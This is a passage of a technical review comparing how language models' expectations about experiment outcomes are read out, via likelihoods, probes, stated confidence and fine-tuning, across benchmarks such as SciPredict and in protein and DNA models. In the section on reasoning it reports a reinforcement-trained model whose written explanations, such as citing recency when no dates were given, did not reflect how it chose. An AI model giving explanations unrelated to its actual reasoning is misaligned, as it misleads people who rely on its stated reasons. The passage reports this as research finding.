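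Counting answers and asking for a probability measure different things. Suppose all 20 answers say that the memory will probably weaken, each with 60% confidence. The count gives 100% but the stated confidence is 60%, so they cannot both be well calibrated.

When a model answers immediately with one word, counting only approximates the token probabilities, which the likelihood channel gives exactly. The two differ when the model reasons first. If c stands for one chain of reasoning, the probability of an answer is:

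p(answer | question) = Σ p(c | question) p(answer | question, c)

The sum runs over every chain the model might write, which is far too many to compute, so researchers estimate it by sampling chains. The token probability at the end of a single chain is a poor estimate, because once the model has written "so freezing should fall", the word "reduced" is almost certain to follow, even if half of the other chains would have ended in "increased".

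Reasoning also lets the model recall relevant facts before it answers, such as what happened when researchers blocked a similar receptor. But if the model recalls something false, the error will influence the answer too.

### Predicting new experiments in the natural sciences

In SciPredict, Sehwag and colleagues asked 15 models 405 questions. Half of the questions are about biology, a quarter about physics and a quarter about chemistry. Of the total, 40% are multiple choice, 32% ask for a written answer and 28% ask for a number. Experts spent 7,380 hours writing and checking the questions, at a cost of $336,000. The researchers turned off web search so the models could not look up the papers.

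One question closely resembles the R study. Mice received foot shocks in a box and spent 45 minutes there the next day without shocks, which normally reduces their fear. During that session, the experimenters used light to activate or silence dopamine inputs to the front or back part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. The model has to predict how each of the four manipulations affects freezing in that session and in a test the day after.

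The experts wrote seven criteria for this answer, and another model graded it as right or wrong. If a right answer has to meet all seven, a model with a 70% chance of meeting each one independently would succeed only 8% of the time. A model can therefore score low on such questions and still know a fair amount of the answer.

Here are the results for four of the models and the human experts, without any extra background information:

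| | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.1% | 24.5% | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7% | 25.1% | 26.3% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.0% | 20.7% | 22.0% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 16.4% | 12.3% | 14.7% |
| Human experts | 8.8% | 23.2% | 26.0% | 20.3% |

Guessing accounts for part of these scores. The multiple-choice questions have three or four options, so a test-taker who guessed on those and got everything else wrong would score about 10% to 13% overall. Llama 3.1 8B scored only slightly higher.

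Gemini 3 Pro beat the experts by five points overall, but nearly all of its lead came from chemistry. Sehwag and colleagues say they matched experts to questions by specialism, but the specialisms they list for the chemistry questions include zoology and digital technologies for education. The experts' low chemistry score may therefore reflect poor matching more than chemists' ability to predict results.

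To test the effect of format, the researchers rewrote the multiple-choice questions as open ones. Accuracy fell for nearly every model, although the experiments were the same. The options can reveal a lot about the answer. In one physics question, three of the four options describe the shock waves as "highly planar", a hint that a physicist planning the experiment would not have.

The numerical questions vary in how much error they allow. One accepts answers within about 10% of the reported value, while another accepts any time between 0.0002 and 0.0042 seconds, so the largest acceptable answer is 21 times the smallest. A model's score on these questions depends on the width of the ranges as well as on its knowledge.

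### Adding background knowledge

The experts also listed background facts for each question, mostly from earlier studies that the paper cited. Adding these facts to the question raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average, and from 23.1% to 27.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. The human experts gained less than one point.

The people who chose the facts already knew the results, so the facts may point towards the answer. For the dopamine question, one fact is that cells in the front of the amygdala drive aversion, while cells in the back drive the pursuit of rewards. That makes it much easier to guess that dopamine has opposite effects in the two parts. A scientist planning the experiment would have to work out which of many known facts mattered.

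Sehwag and colleagues turned each of these facts into a question and found that every model could already answer more than 70% of the questions. They then removed the facts each model knew from the list it was given. This lowered accuracy for most models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which fell from 26.9% to 23.2%. Reminding a model of something it can already recall seems to help it make the prediction, so a wrong prediction made without the reminder doesn't show that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

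Background facts were less helpful when the models wrote them themselves before answering. Accuracy fell from 19.8% to 15.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini but rose from 23.1% to 25.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that self-written background usually lowers accuracy, though these two results suggest that the effect depends heavily on the model.

### Confidence that does not track accuracy

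Each model also rated its confidence from 1 to 5, along with the question's difficulty and feasibility (how predictable the result was without running the experiment). Accuracy stayed near 20% whatever the rating. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average confidence of 4.7 and was right 17% of the time.

The human experts' ratings were far more useful. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. Since they were right on 20% of all questions, at most about a fifth of the questions can have been in the most feasible group. A laboratory could rely on the experts' predictions for that group and run experiments for the rest.

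An example from particle physics suggests how the experts recognised these questions. One expert, asked for a ratio measured in collisions of gold nuclei, had found a value of about 0.4 from an earlier run of the same experiment. The expert rated the question as very feasible and answered 0.4, the top of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40. The expert cited specific papers and may have looked them up, which the models could not do. The expert also rated the question's feasibility after seeing the background facts. Some of the experts' advantage may therefore come from having more information.

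The models also did better on the questions that experts rated as feasible. Some results are therefore easier for both people and models to predict, but the models' own ratings did not identify them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings, for example, were nearly all 4 or 5, which left little room to separate good predictions from bad ones.

Sehwag and colleagues give a second reason, besides lack of access, for using stated confidence instead of token probabilities. Token probabilities measure how predictable individual tokens are, and combining them into a score for a whole sentence often fails to capture how uncertain the claim is. This is a sound objection when answers are written out, because the same claim can be phrased in many ways. The case for stated confidence is weaker for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, and for the Llama and Qwen models, whose weights are public.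 Comparing stated confidence with token probabilities or repeated samples on those questions would show whether the models lack a useful measure of confidence or have one but fail to state it.

A model's stated confidence can be informative elsewhere. In the news forecasts that Sarfati and colleagues studied, it predicted which answers were correct at least as well as a probe did, but the model had extra training in forecasting.

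### Predicting which AI idea will work

AI research suits these tests because its results are often scores on standard benchmarks. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* tests whether a model can predict which of two ideas from the same paper, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, will do better on more benchmarks. The test set has 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1.

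GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with a search tool that summarised earlier papers. The researchers then fine-tuned it, changing its weights by training it further on 6,000 older pairs with known winners. Its accuracy rose to 77%.

The researchers describe the untuned models as no better than random guessing, but this is hard to judge because their scoring rule counts an answer as wrong if it changes with the order of the ideas. Under this rule, random guessing scores 25%, but a model that had no useful information and always picked the same idea in both orders would score 50%. A score of 52% could come from a model like that, or from one that already had substantial information about which ideas work and was consistent on 70% of pairs and right on about three quarters of those.

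For comparison, 25 human experts judged 45 pairs on language processing, with five experts voting on each pair. The majority vote was right on 48.9% of pairs and the tuned system on 64.4%, a difference of seven pairs. Choosing the best-performing expert on each topic after the fact raised the experts' accuracy to 60%.

The researchers also tested the system on 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, which rules out leakage from published papers. It was right on 21, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve. Each pair compared a new idea with its baseline, so always choosing the baseline might also score well if most of the new ideas failed.

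Papers usually report that their own method wins, so a tuned model could score well by spotting the newer idea. The researchers measured accuracy separately on pairs where the newer idea won and pairs where it lost, and the results were similar. They also added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which made little difference. Across 289 other features suggested by a language model, accuracy averaged 81% when the feature favoured the winner and 69% when it didn't. Superficial features may therefore explain some of the score, but probably not most of it.

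In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) found that much smaller models can learn the same task. They collected 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. It scored 77.1% on the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for an untuned GPT-5. Inconsistent answers again counted as wrong.

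The main test set could include papers published before the training cutoff, so the results on it don't show that the small model can forecast. Mule and colleagues also built a set of 705 pairs from other fields, using papers from 2024 onwards. The same tuned model scored 45.7% on this set, about the same as GPT-5 at 46.0%, and the best of their other tuned models scored 49.1%. Even this set may include papers that models released in 2025 were trained on.

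### Does tuning reveal an expectation or teach one?

Tuning may have taught GPT-4.1 to use information it already had about which idea wins. It may also have taught the model something new, because the 6,000 solved examples contain information about which kinds of ideas tend to win. The 2025 study takes the first view and describes tuning as a way of eliciting a capability.

Part of the improvement requires no knowledge of research. The untuned Qwen3-8B scored 20.1%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it often changed its answer when the order of a pair was switched. After tuning, it was consistent on more than 85% of pairs. Consistency alone could raise the score of a model that guesses from 25% to 50%, but going from 50% to 77% requires information about the ideas.

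Some of that information seems to come from the original training. Fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5 on the same 6,000 pairs raised its accuracy only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so the examples were not enough by themselves. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, and it would have known little about recent AI research. But it may also have been worse at learning from examples, and the comparison can't separate these two explanations.

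The small Qwen model's success suggests that the examples supplied a large part of what it needed. Its lower score in other fields fits this, although those pairs were also harder for GPT-5. The best evidence that Qwen learned something general is that one version trained by Mule and colleagues scored 67.5% on the pairs from the 2025 study without further tuning.

Linear probes have a similar problem, but tuning can change the whole model. A researcher who tuned a model on 400 studies of receptor blockers would not know whether its answer about R came from the original model or from the tuning. To test this, the researcher could tune separate copies of the original model on 20, 100 and 400 studies. If 20 were enough to reach nearly full accuracy, the tuning probably taught the model how to answer rather than which receptors matter. The researcher could also tune a much smaller model on the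 same studies to see how well it did without broad scientific knowledge. The distinction matters to anyone studying the original model's expectations, but a laboratory that only wants good predictions can ignore it.

### When reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering had mixed effects in these tests. GPT-5 scored 57.7% with little reasoning and 61.1% with a lot. The untuned Qwen3-8B improved from 20.1% to 25.3%, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 30.0% to 27.4%.

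Training on reasoning did not always help either. In the 2025 study, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write reasons for its answers, kept those that led to the right answer, and tuned the model on them. The tuned model scored 48%, compared with 77% for the version tuned on the winners alone. Some of the reasons they kept may have been bad even though the answers were right, especially since the model was right only about half the time.

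Mule and colleagues trained Qwen with reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct final choice and a proper format, but not good reasoning. One version stopped writing reasoning partway through training. After the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated three or four sentences before choosing, and it still scored 72.7%. Another version sometimes said that an idea would win because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. A model's explanation for a prediction about R may therefore have little to do with how it made the prediction.

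### Predicting how large an effect will be

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) asked five recent models for a number rather than a choice of winner, since a choice doesn't show the margin. The researchers started from working solutions to eight old competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, and had models propose 288 changes, half meant to improve the score and half to make it worse. Coding agents then carried out the changes, and 269 gave usable results.

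Each model received the code, the current score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. To combine results across competitions, the researchers divided each change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the changes in that competition.

| Model | R² | Slope | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
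| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

R² measures how closely the predictions followed the results on a scale from 0 to 1. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea with the highest predicted result would achieve, on average, √R² of the best idea's gain, which is 70% for Opus 5.5. R² varied widely between competitions. For GPT-6 Astra, it was 0.81 in one and 0.02 in another.

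More reasoning helped the three strongest models. For Opus 5.5, R² rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest, but it hardly changed for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

The slope describes how much predictions changed with results. When a change improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of about 1.2σ on average. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of changes. But a good forecaster with incomplete information would show the same pattern, because nobody can tell in advance exactly which ideas will have extreme results.

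A researcher choosing between ideas starts with the prediction and needs to know what result to expect from it. This depends on the slope of actual improvement on predicted improvement, which is R² divided by the slope in the table. For Opus 5.5 it is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.80, so when the model predicts an improvement of 1σ, the actual improvement averages about 0.8σ. The slope is 0.68 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.62 for Kimi K3, so all three models' predictions are too large for someone using them this way.

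These results come from new experiments, so publication bias does not affect them. But the competitions are old, and the models may have been trained on discussions of what worked. In a contest to predict which requests for free pizza would succeed, one proposal added a column for the giver's username. The column improved the score by 2.75σ, and Opus 5.5 had predicted 2.96σ. The model could have worked out that a known giver usually means a successful request, or learned this from earlier entrants.

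Bansal and colleagues cite *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer, *Nature*, 2026) as evidence that models overestimate effect sizes in the social sciences. This may not contradict their own finding, since the same predictions can look too small or too large depending on which slope a researcher calculates. If models do overestimate these effects, one possible reason is publication bias in the literature they learned from. The same could happen with fear memory, where a model might predict that blocking R reduces freezing from 60% to 30% because small positive studies often reported drops of that size.

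Giving a model solved examples in the question can make its numerical answers more accurate, but it makes it harder to tell what the model expected before seeing them. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) tested five language models on six datasets released after the models' training cutoffs. With 100 examples, the models' R² ranged from 0.76 to 0.90, against 0.83 to 0.85 for the three best conventional machine-learning methods. The conventional methods use no knowledge from scientific text and did about as well, so the examples may account for most of the language models' accuracy. Only three of the datasets came from experiments, and the other three recorded bicycle and bus use.

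### Forecasting what researchers will study

A researcher can also ask a model what a field will work on next, without describing an experiment. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built IdeaForecastBench to test this, with 624 cases covering 52 machine learning topics at 12 monthly cutoff dates. In each case, they give a model earlier papers on the topic and ask it for five ideas, which they compare with papers from roughly the next three months.

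A search program finds the ten later papers closest to each idea, and a language model scores how well each paper matches the idea's problem, method and details. An idea counts as a hit if a paper closely matches its problem and method and carries out at least part of its central proposal.

One of the best scores came from Qwen2.5-14B when it summarised the recent papers before making its forecasts. At least one of its five ideas was a hit in 95.4% of cases, but only 55% of the individual ideas were hits. Having five attempts raises the score considerably, since even ideas with a 30% chance each would produce at least one hit 83% of the time if they were independent. Each case also has 313 later papers on average, which makes a hit more likely.

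Broad forecasts also match later papers more easily. For the fear memory literature, "researchers will test receptor blockers after memory recall" would match many papers, while "blocking R immediately after recall will reduce freezing by a third" might match none. Li and colleagues had a language model rate each forecast in a sample from 0 to 12 for how general it was, without seeing the later papers. Forecasts made from summaries averaged 6.5 for Qwen2.5-14B and 3.6 for GPT-4.1, which had a hit in only 75.6% of cases. Across the sample, the most general forecasts were about twice as likely to be hits as the most specific ones.

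A stricter rule for matching the details left most of Qwen's lead in place. But a later paper can match every detail of an idea that has few details, so Li and colleagues leave open whether the models can anticipate new research precisely. Their matching may also be unreliable, since human judges in an earlier version of the test agreed only slightly more than expected by chance.

The forecasts may still be useful for seeing where a field is heading. But they predict what researchers will publish, as ForeSCITE's pairs of terms did, and a hit doesn't show that the idea worked. A good baseline would be to score five recent papers as if they were forecasts, because researchers often continue what they are already doing.

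### Why the scores cannot rank the channels

The likelihood channel scored 81% on BrainBench, while direct answers scored at most 26% on SciPredict without background facts. It would be easy to conclude that likelihoods are the better way to read out a model's expectation. But the two tests differ in nearly everything that affects a score:

| Test | Task | Score from guessing | Experts | Models |
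|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBench | Pick the real abstract from two | 50% | 63% | 81% on average |
| SciPredict | Pick an option, write a result or give a number | About 10–13% | 20% | 14–26% |
| AI research pairs, 2025 | Pick the better idea twice, in both orders | 25%, or 50% if always consistent | 49% on 45 pairs | 52% untuned, 77% tuned |
| Kaggle changes, 2026 | Give a number, scored here for direction | About 50% | Not tested | 69–82% |

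Direct answers did as well in the last row as likelihoods did on BrainBench, so a method's score depends heavily on the task. Adjusting for guessing would not make the scores comparable. An altered abstract can contain traces of editing, and a SciPredict answer can fail because one of seven details is wrong. The experts' scores differ by more than 40 points between the first two tests, so the questions must differ greatly in difficulty. The BrainBench study also used models from 2023 or earlier, while SciPredict used mostly models from 2025.

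The question format can change a score even when the channel stays the same, as happened with the rewritten SciPredict questions. A fair comparison for R would give one model the same description of the study and the same three possible outcomes for every channel, then collect the model's likelihoods, a probe's prediction and the model's written answer. Repeating this over several hundred unresolved findings would show which channel was right most often.

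## Comparisons of several readouts on the same model

Several studies compare two or three channels on the same model and the same items, which avoids the main problem in comparing BrainBench with SciPredict. However, these studies cover grammar, sales records and genetic mutations rather than unresolved findings.

In these comparisons, a probe can do better than a likelihood or a plain question just because it was trained on labels, even if the hidden states contain no more information than the model's answers.

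### Measuring a probability and asking about it

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) tested whether a model's answers to questions about language match its token probabilities. For example, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The researcher can also put that phrase inside a question about which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as answers. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same two probabilities both times.

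In the word tasks, the questions took three forms. The simplest ended with the unfinished sentence, so the answer followed it directly. Another added an opening that told the model it was a helpful writing assistant. The most complex put the question after the sentence, which separated the sentence from the answer. Hu and Levy measured probabilities in every condition instead of sampling text, so the results do not depend on random sampling or on a grader.

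They gave four tasks to three sizes of Flan-T5 and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5:

| Task | Items |
|---|---|
| Predict the last word of a sentence | 384 simple statements and 222 news sentences |
| Choose the more plausible last word ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview") | 395 pairs |
| Judge whether a single sentence is good English | 735 pairs, one sentence at a time |
| Choose the better of two sentences | The same 735 pairs, shown together |

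The direct measurement gave the best result in nearly every case. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words best when prompted as a writing assistant. The two GPT-3.5 models also did relatively well on plausibility with the most complex question. In general, the further a question was from plain word prediction, the less its results correlated with the direct measurements.

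Models that did better than chance also judged grammar more accurately when the question showed both sentences. For R, this is a reason to put all possible outcomes in one question instead of asking separately whether freezing will fall and whether it will rise.

Hu and Levy explain the gap by noting that a question tests two abilities. The model's probabilities have to favour the right word, and the model also has to report this in its answer. But the tasks also favour the direct method. When the question is which word is most likely to come next, it is about the token probabilities themselves. Token probabilities have no such advantage on a question about R, which concerns mice.

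The study also left out much of what makes asking models questions useful today: solved examples, a chance to reason, and chat models, which it excluded because OpenAI did not provide their token probabilities. More reasoning improved the strongest models' predictions in the Kaggle experiments, and a probability measured right after the question would miss that improvement.

The news sentences come from March 2023, after the models' training data ended, so they are the items most like unresolved findings. However, each item gave the model a headline and all but the last word of the article's first sentence, and supplying that word may take little more than completing a phrase. The study is a good reason to distrust a one-word answer about R from an older model. It does not show that comparing the likelihoods of two abstracts would beat a reasoned answer from a model released in 2026. Luo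 and colleagues suspected that prompting would be less reliable on BrainBench, but they did not test this.

### Grammar in likelihoods and hidden states

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, compared likelihoods with a linear probe on six newer base models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. They damaged copies of 50,000 sentences from books and newspapers by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, then trained the probe to tell the intact sentences from the damaged ones using the hidden state at the last token. They then tested the probe on existing collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The likelihood score was the average log-probability per token.

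The ranges in the table cover the 95% intervals of all six models. BLiMP consists of matched pairs, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself", while CoLA's sentences are unrelated.

| Test | Likelihood | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, choosing within each pair (accuracy) | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, ranking all sentences together (AUROC) | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, ranking all sentences together (AUROC) | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |

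The training errors were much cruder than the test errors, so the probe can't have succeeded just by recognising errors it had seen before. It also worked in other languages. With Gemma 2 9B, the probe trained on English had an AUROC of 0.83 on Swedish sentences, compared with 0.66 for the likelihood.

The likelihood was much more competitive within pairs than when all the sentences were ranked together. Two sentences in a pair share nearly all their words, so the effect of rare words and unusual subjects mostly cancels out. In a ranking of all the sentences, a model may well give "The key to the cabinets are on the table", which contains a common mistake, a higher probability than a correct sentence about something unusual. Within pairs, the likelihood beat the probe in all six models on two of BLiMP's twelve areas of grammar, and in all four models tested on Dutch pairs.

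In the receptor study, comparing two outcomes of the same experiment is like choosing within a pair, so the likelihood has a fair chance of working. Ranking 200 receptors by the likelihood of an abstract that reports weaker memory is more like ranking unrelated sentences, because the rarity of each receptor's name also affects the likelihood. A researcher could reduce this problem by ranking the receptors by the gap in likelihood between the two outcomes.

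When Wang and colleagues tested plausibility, the result reversed, and the likelihood did better than the grammar probe. Both sentences in each pair were grammatical, but one described a less plausible event, such as an actor winning a battle instead of an award. Predicting an experiment is more like judging plausibility than judging grammar, but this result is not evidence that likelihoods would beat a probe on R, because the probe here was trained on grammar labels. A probe trained on plausibility labels might have done much better.

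The researchers also gave the probe the likelihood alongside the hidden states, but this did not consistently improve its results on grammar. They then trained a regression to predict the likelihood from the hidden states. Using only the last token's hidden state, it explained between 51% and 68% of the variation in the average log-probability, depending on the model.

Some overlap is unavoidable, because a model computes its token probabilities from its hidden states. But the overlap was only partial, and the part of the likelihood that the regression missed could still be useful for other tasks. On Mishra and colleagues' physics problems, a classifier based on token probabilities came close to the probe. A researcher studying R should therefore test the likelihood gap as an extra input rather than assume the probe already captures that information.

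Wang and colleagues also prompted the models, which allows a comparison of three readouts on the same models. They showed each model a few solved examples, asked whether a new sentence was acceptable, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The probe was more accurate than these answers for every model on every dataset. But base models are not built to answer questions, and the smaller ones scored close to chance on BLiMP. The scoring method may also have lowered the accuracy of the answers. A model that gave "Yes" a higher probability than "No" for every sentence would score 50% on BLiMP, even if the gap was larger for the grammatical sentences. Ranking the sentences by this gap would show whether the answers contained more information than their accuracy suggests.

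### A probe against the model's own forecast

Time-series foundation models learn from large collections of numerical records, such as daily sales, and can forecast new series without further training. In *When, Not How Much*, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) used them to predict when activity would occur in series that are mostly zeros, such as sales of a rarely bought product. Each model received a year of daily data or two weeks of hourly data, and the task was to rank the next 64 days or hours by how likely each was to contain any activity.

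These models normally forecast an amount, which mixes two things:

expected amount = probability of any activity × expected amount if there is activity

Suppose a shop has a 40% chance of selling an item on Monday, and sells two on average if it sells any. On Tuesday the chance is 10% and the average is ten. The expected amounts are 0.8 and 1.0, so a ranking by expected amount puts Tuesday first, although a sale is four times as likely on Monday. Many of the models forecast the median instead of the mean. The median is zero for both days, because on each day no sale is more likely than a sale, so it can't distinguish between them.

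Schoess and von Wangenheim trained linear probes on the hidden states of six models to predict activity, and tested them on five datasets. They scored each ranking of periods by average precision, which is higher when active periods are near the top, and rescaled it so that a random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The probe beat the model's own forecast in 29 of 30 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives the probe's median lead, across the six models, over that forecast and three controls.

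| Probe compared with | Amazon purchases | Favorita sales | M5 sales | New York taxis | Wikipedia views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own forecast | +0.006 | +0.082 | +0.032 | +0.015 | +0.047 |
| Logistic regression on the raw data | +0.002 | +0.008 | −0.002 | +0.087 | +0.033 |
| LightGBM on the raw data | 0.000 | −0.020 | +0.002 | −0.001 | −0.115 |
| The same probe on random weights | +0.005 | +0.070 | +0.031 | +0.094 | +0.021 |

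In the first row, only the probe had labels, so its gain over the forecast may not come from the hidden states. In the next two rows, both methods had labels. Logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as the probe, used the raw series, and the probe beat it in 22 of 30 cases. Part of that lead may come from rescaling, because the models rescale each series and the regression did not. On the taxi data, fitting the regression to the test year raised its score by 0.086, about as much as the probe's median lead.

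LightGBM, a stronger method that combines many decision trees, did better than the probe in 17 cases and worse in seven, with no clear difference in the other six. A company that had the labels and only wanted good predictions could often do without the foundation model.

Probes on randomly initialised copies beat the original model's forecast in 15 of 30 cases, which further weakens the result in the first row. A probe that outperforms a model's own prediction is therefore weak evidence that training gave the model extra knowledge. The last row is better evidence. The trained weights did better in 26 cases, and the four exceptions all came from one model, Timer.

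Schoess and von Wangenheim also trained the same kind of classifier on each model's outputs, so that both readouts had labels. This is a closer test of whether the hidden states contain more than the forecast. The probes still did better on Favorita, M5 and Wikipedia, so labels alone can't explain their lead over the forecast, at least on those datasets.

The outputs also improved without any labels. For models that reported a median, the researchers instead averaged several points of the predicted distribution. This average separates a day with a 40% chance of a sale from one with a 10% chance, while the median is zero for both. The change improved the ranking for most of those models, and on M5 and the taxi data, the best of these averages beat most of the probes. Asking a model only whether each of 200 receptor blockers will weaken memory loses information in a similar way. If the model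 gives each less than an even chance, it will answer "no" 200 times, while asking for probabilities could still produce a useful ranking.

In four of the datasets, the training and test series covered the same dates, so a probe could learn from one product that a particular week was busy and apply this to another. That would not be possible when forecasting a finding that nobody has reported. The taxi data did not have this problem because the training and test series came from different years. All six probes still beat the forecasts there, but the median gain was only 0.015.

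### Likelihoods and trained predictors for mutations

Models of proteins and DNA are the closest of these cases to scientific forecasting, because the answers come from laboratory measurements. In a typical experiment, scientists make thousands of versions of a protein, each with a small change, and measure how well each one works. They measure harmful, harmless and helpful changes alike, so selective publication, which distorts the fear memory literature, is much less of a problem.

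A protein language model learns from natural sequences the way a text model learns from text. If a mutation makes a sequence much less probable under the model, it has probably been rare in evolution, perhaps because it damages the protein. The change in likelihood can therefore be used to score mutations without labels. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) describes such scores from one model, ESM-1v, as comparable to those of DeepSequence, an established method that does not use a language model.

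*Linear Fitness Subspace in Protein Language Models Enables Sample-Efficient Directed Evolution* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares likelihood scores with predictors trained on hidden states, using ten protein experiments. The predictors' input features have 1,280 dimensions, matching the 650-million-weight version of ESM-2, so comparing the predictors with that model's likelihood scores is the closest to a same-model comparison. The table gives rank correlations with the measured effects for some of the experiments.

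| Experiment | ESM-2 likelihood, no labels | Trained on 5% of the variants | Trained on 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPG1 | 0.301 | 0.915 | 0.973 |
| P53 | 0.432 | 0.713 | 0.874 |
| PTEN | 0.519 | 0.500 | 0.593 |
| BLAT (Jacquier) | 0.704 | 0.554 | 0.702 |
| Average of all ten | 0.535 | 0.686 | 0.825 |

With 5% of the labels, the trained predictor did better than the likelihood in eight of the ten experiments. Ma and colleagues describe the gains on the two BLAT experiments as small but positive, yet in one of them the likelihood did better even when the predictor had half of the labels. They also report the average of 0.825 for a nonlinear network on the same features, compared with 0.763 for a linear regression.

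To explain the gap, they look at how a mutation changes the hidden state at its own position:

δ = h(mutant) − h(original)

Both the likelihood score and the measured effect are then roughly weighted sums of the numbers in δ:

likelihood score ≈ b + w₀ · δ
measured effect ≈ w · δ

The weights w₀ are the same whatever the experiment measures, while w differs between, for example, stability and binding. The likelihood predicts the effect well if w₀ and w point in similar directions. Otherwise, fitting to a few labels can give a better direction. When the numbers in δ are uncorrelated and equally variable, the correlation between the two sums is the cosine of the angle between w₀ and w. A correlation of 0.3, as for SPG1, would then mean an angle of about 72 degrees.

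The choice of hidden state mattered as much as having labels. When Ma and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the whole protein instead of using δ, a linear regression reached only 0.574, hardly better than the likelihood, which needed no labels. A probe on the R study could similarly lose most of its advantage if it used the wrong layer or token.

The trained predictors learned from other mutations of the same protein, measured in the same experiment. Such labels are rarely available for an unresolved finding. To get equivalent labels for R, a laboratory would have to test some of the 200 receptors in its own mice before predicting the rest. Testing 5% of them would provide only ten labels, while 5% of an experiment with thousands of mutations provides a hundred or more. Training on other laboratories' studies of other drugs would be harder, and the protein results give no estimate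 of how well it would work.

### Evo 2 on a breast cancer gene

Evo 2 is a DNA model trained on 9.3 trillion base pairs from all kinds of organisms. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested it on BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations raise the risk of breast cancer. An earlier laboratory study had measured whether each of 3,893 single-letter changes stopped the gene from working.

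The researchers first scored each change by how much it lowered the likelihood of the surrounding DNA. Across changes in the protein-coding and noncoding parts of the gene combined, this score did better than every other model they tested without extra training. They then trained a neural network on Evo 2's embeddings and tested it on 779 of the changes. Its AUROC was 0.95 for all changes and 0.94 for coding changes, where it did better than every score they compared it with.

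This network had several layers, so it could find patterns that a linear probe would miss, and it trained on up to about 3,100 labelled changes from the same gene. Each DNA position allows three possible changes, so unless the researchers kept all changes at a position in either the training set or the test set, the network may have learned about a test position from its other changes. The result shows that the embeddings are useful for filling gaps in a partly measured gene. A fairer test for unresolved findings would be to train the network on some genes and predict the effects of changes in another.

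Leakage is unlikely to affect the likelihood score in this comparison. The only human genome in Evo 2's training data was the standard reference genome, so the model had no human variants to memorise.

*Beyond the Black Box* independently tests Evo 2's likelihood score on ACVRL1, a gene linked to a blood vessel disorder. The AUROC was 0.797 on 309 variants, but only 13 of these were probably harmless, so the 95% interval is wide, from 0.656 to 0.921. On the 39 variants that several other methods could also score, the AUROC fell to 0.708, while classifiers trained on this gene reached 0.903 and 0.925. Those classifiers don't use Evo 2's hidden states, so their higher AUROCs don't show what the hidden states contain. The drop from 0.797 to 0.708 shows how much the AUROC can change with the choice of variants, even with the same model and readout.

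*DART-Eval*, a benchmark for DNA models, scores a variant by the cosine distance between the embeddings of the two versions of the sequence, by the difference in their log-likelihoods, and with models trained on labelled measurements. As with the receptors, the cosine distance can suggest that a variant has an effect, but not the direction of that effect. The benchmark uses likelihoods only for models that split DNA into tokens in a fixed way, because in other models changing one letter can change how the whole sequence is split.

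### When a likely sequence is not a good one

*In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (2025) found that models gave abnormally high likelihoods to proteins containing repeated patterns. The model can predict the second copy of a pattern from the first, so repetition makes the sequence more probable without making the protein work any better. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, were especially prone to this. A scientific abstract that states its result three times could likewise get a higher likelihood than one that states it once, so both versions of the R abstract should mention the outcome equally often.

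The same work cites evidence that models assign higher likelihoods to proteins from some species than to their counterparts from others. So a likelihood can depend on which organisms are common in the training data, much as a scientific model's likelihoods can depend on what laboratories usually publish.

Larger models do not necessarily solve these problems. *ProGen2* (2022) reports that the average correlation between likelihood and measured effects peaked in a model with 764 million weights and then fell as the models grew, even though the larger ones captured natural sequences better. In the ten experiments that Ma and colleagues used, the average was likewise higher for the 650-million-weight ESM-2 (0.535) than for the 15-billion-weight version (0.467). Larger models trained on scientific papers could also get better at predicting the text without getting better at predicting experimental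 results, because they might learn the literature's biases more exactly.

### Which readouts had labels

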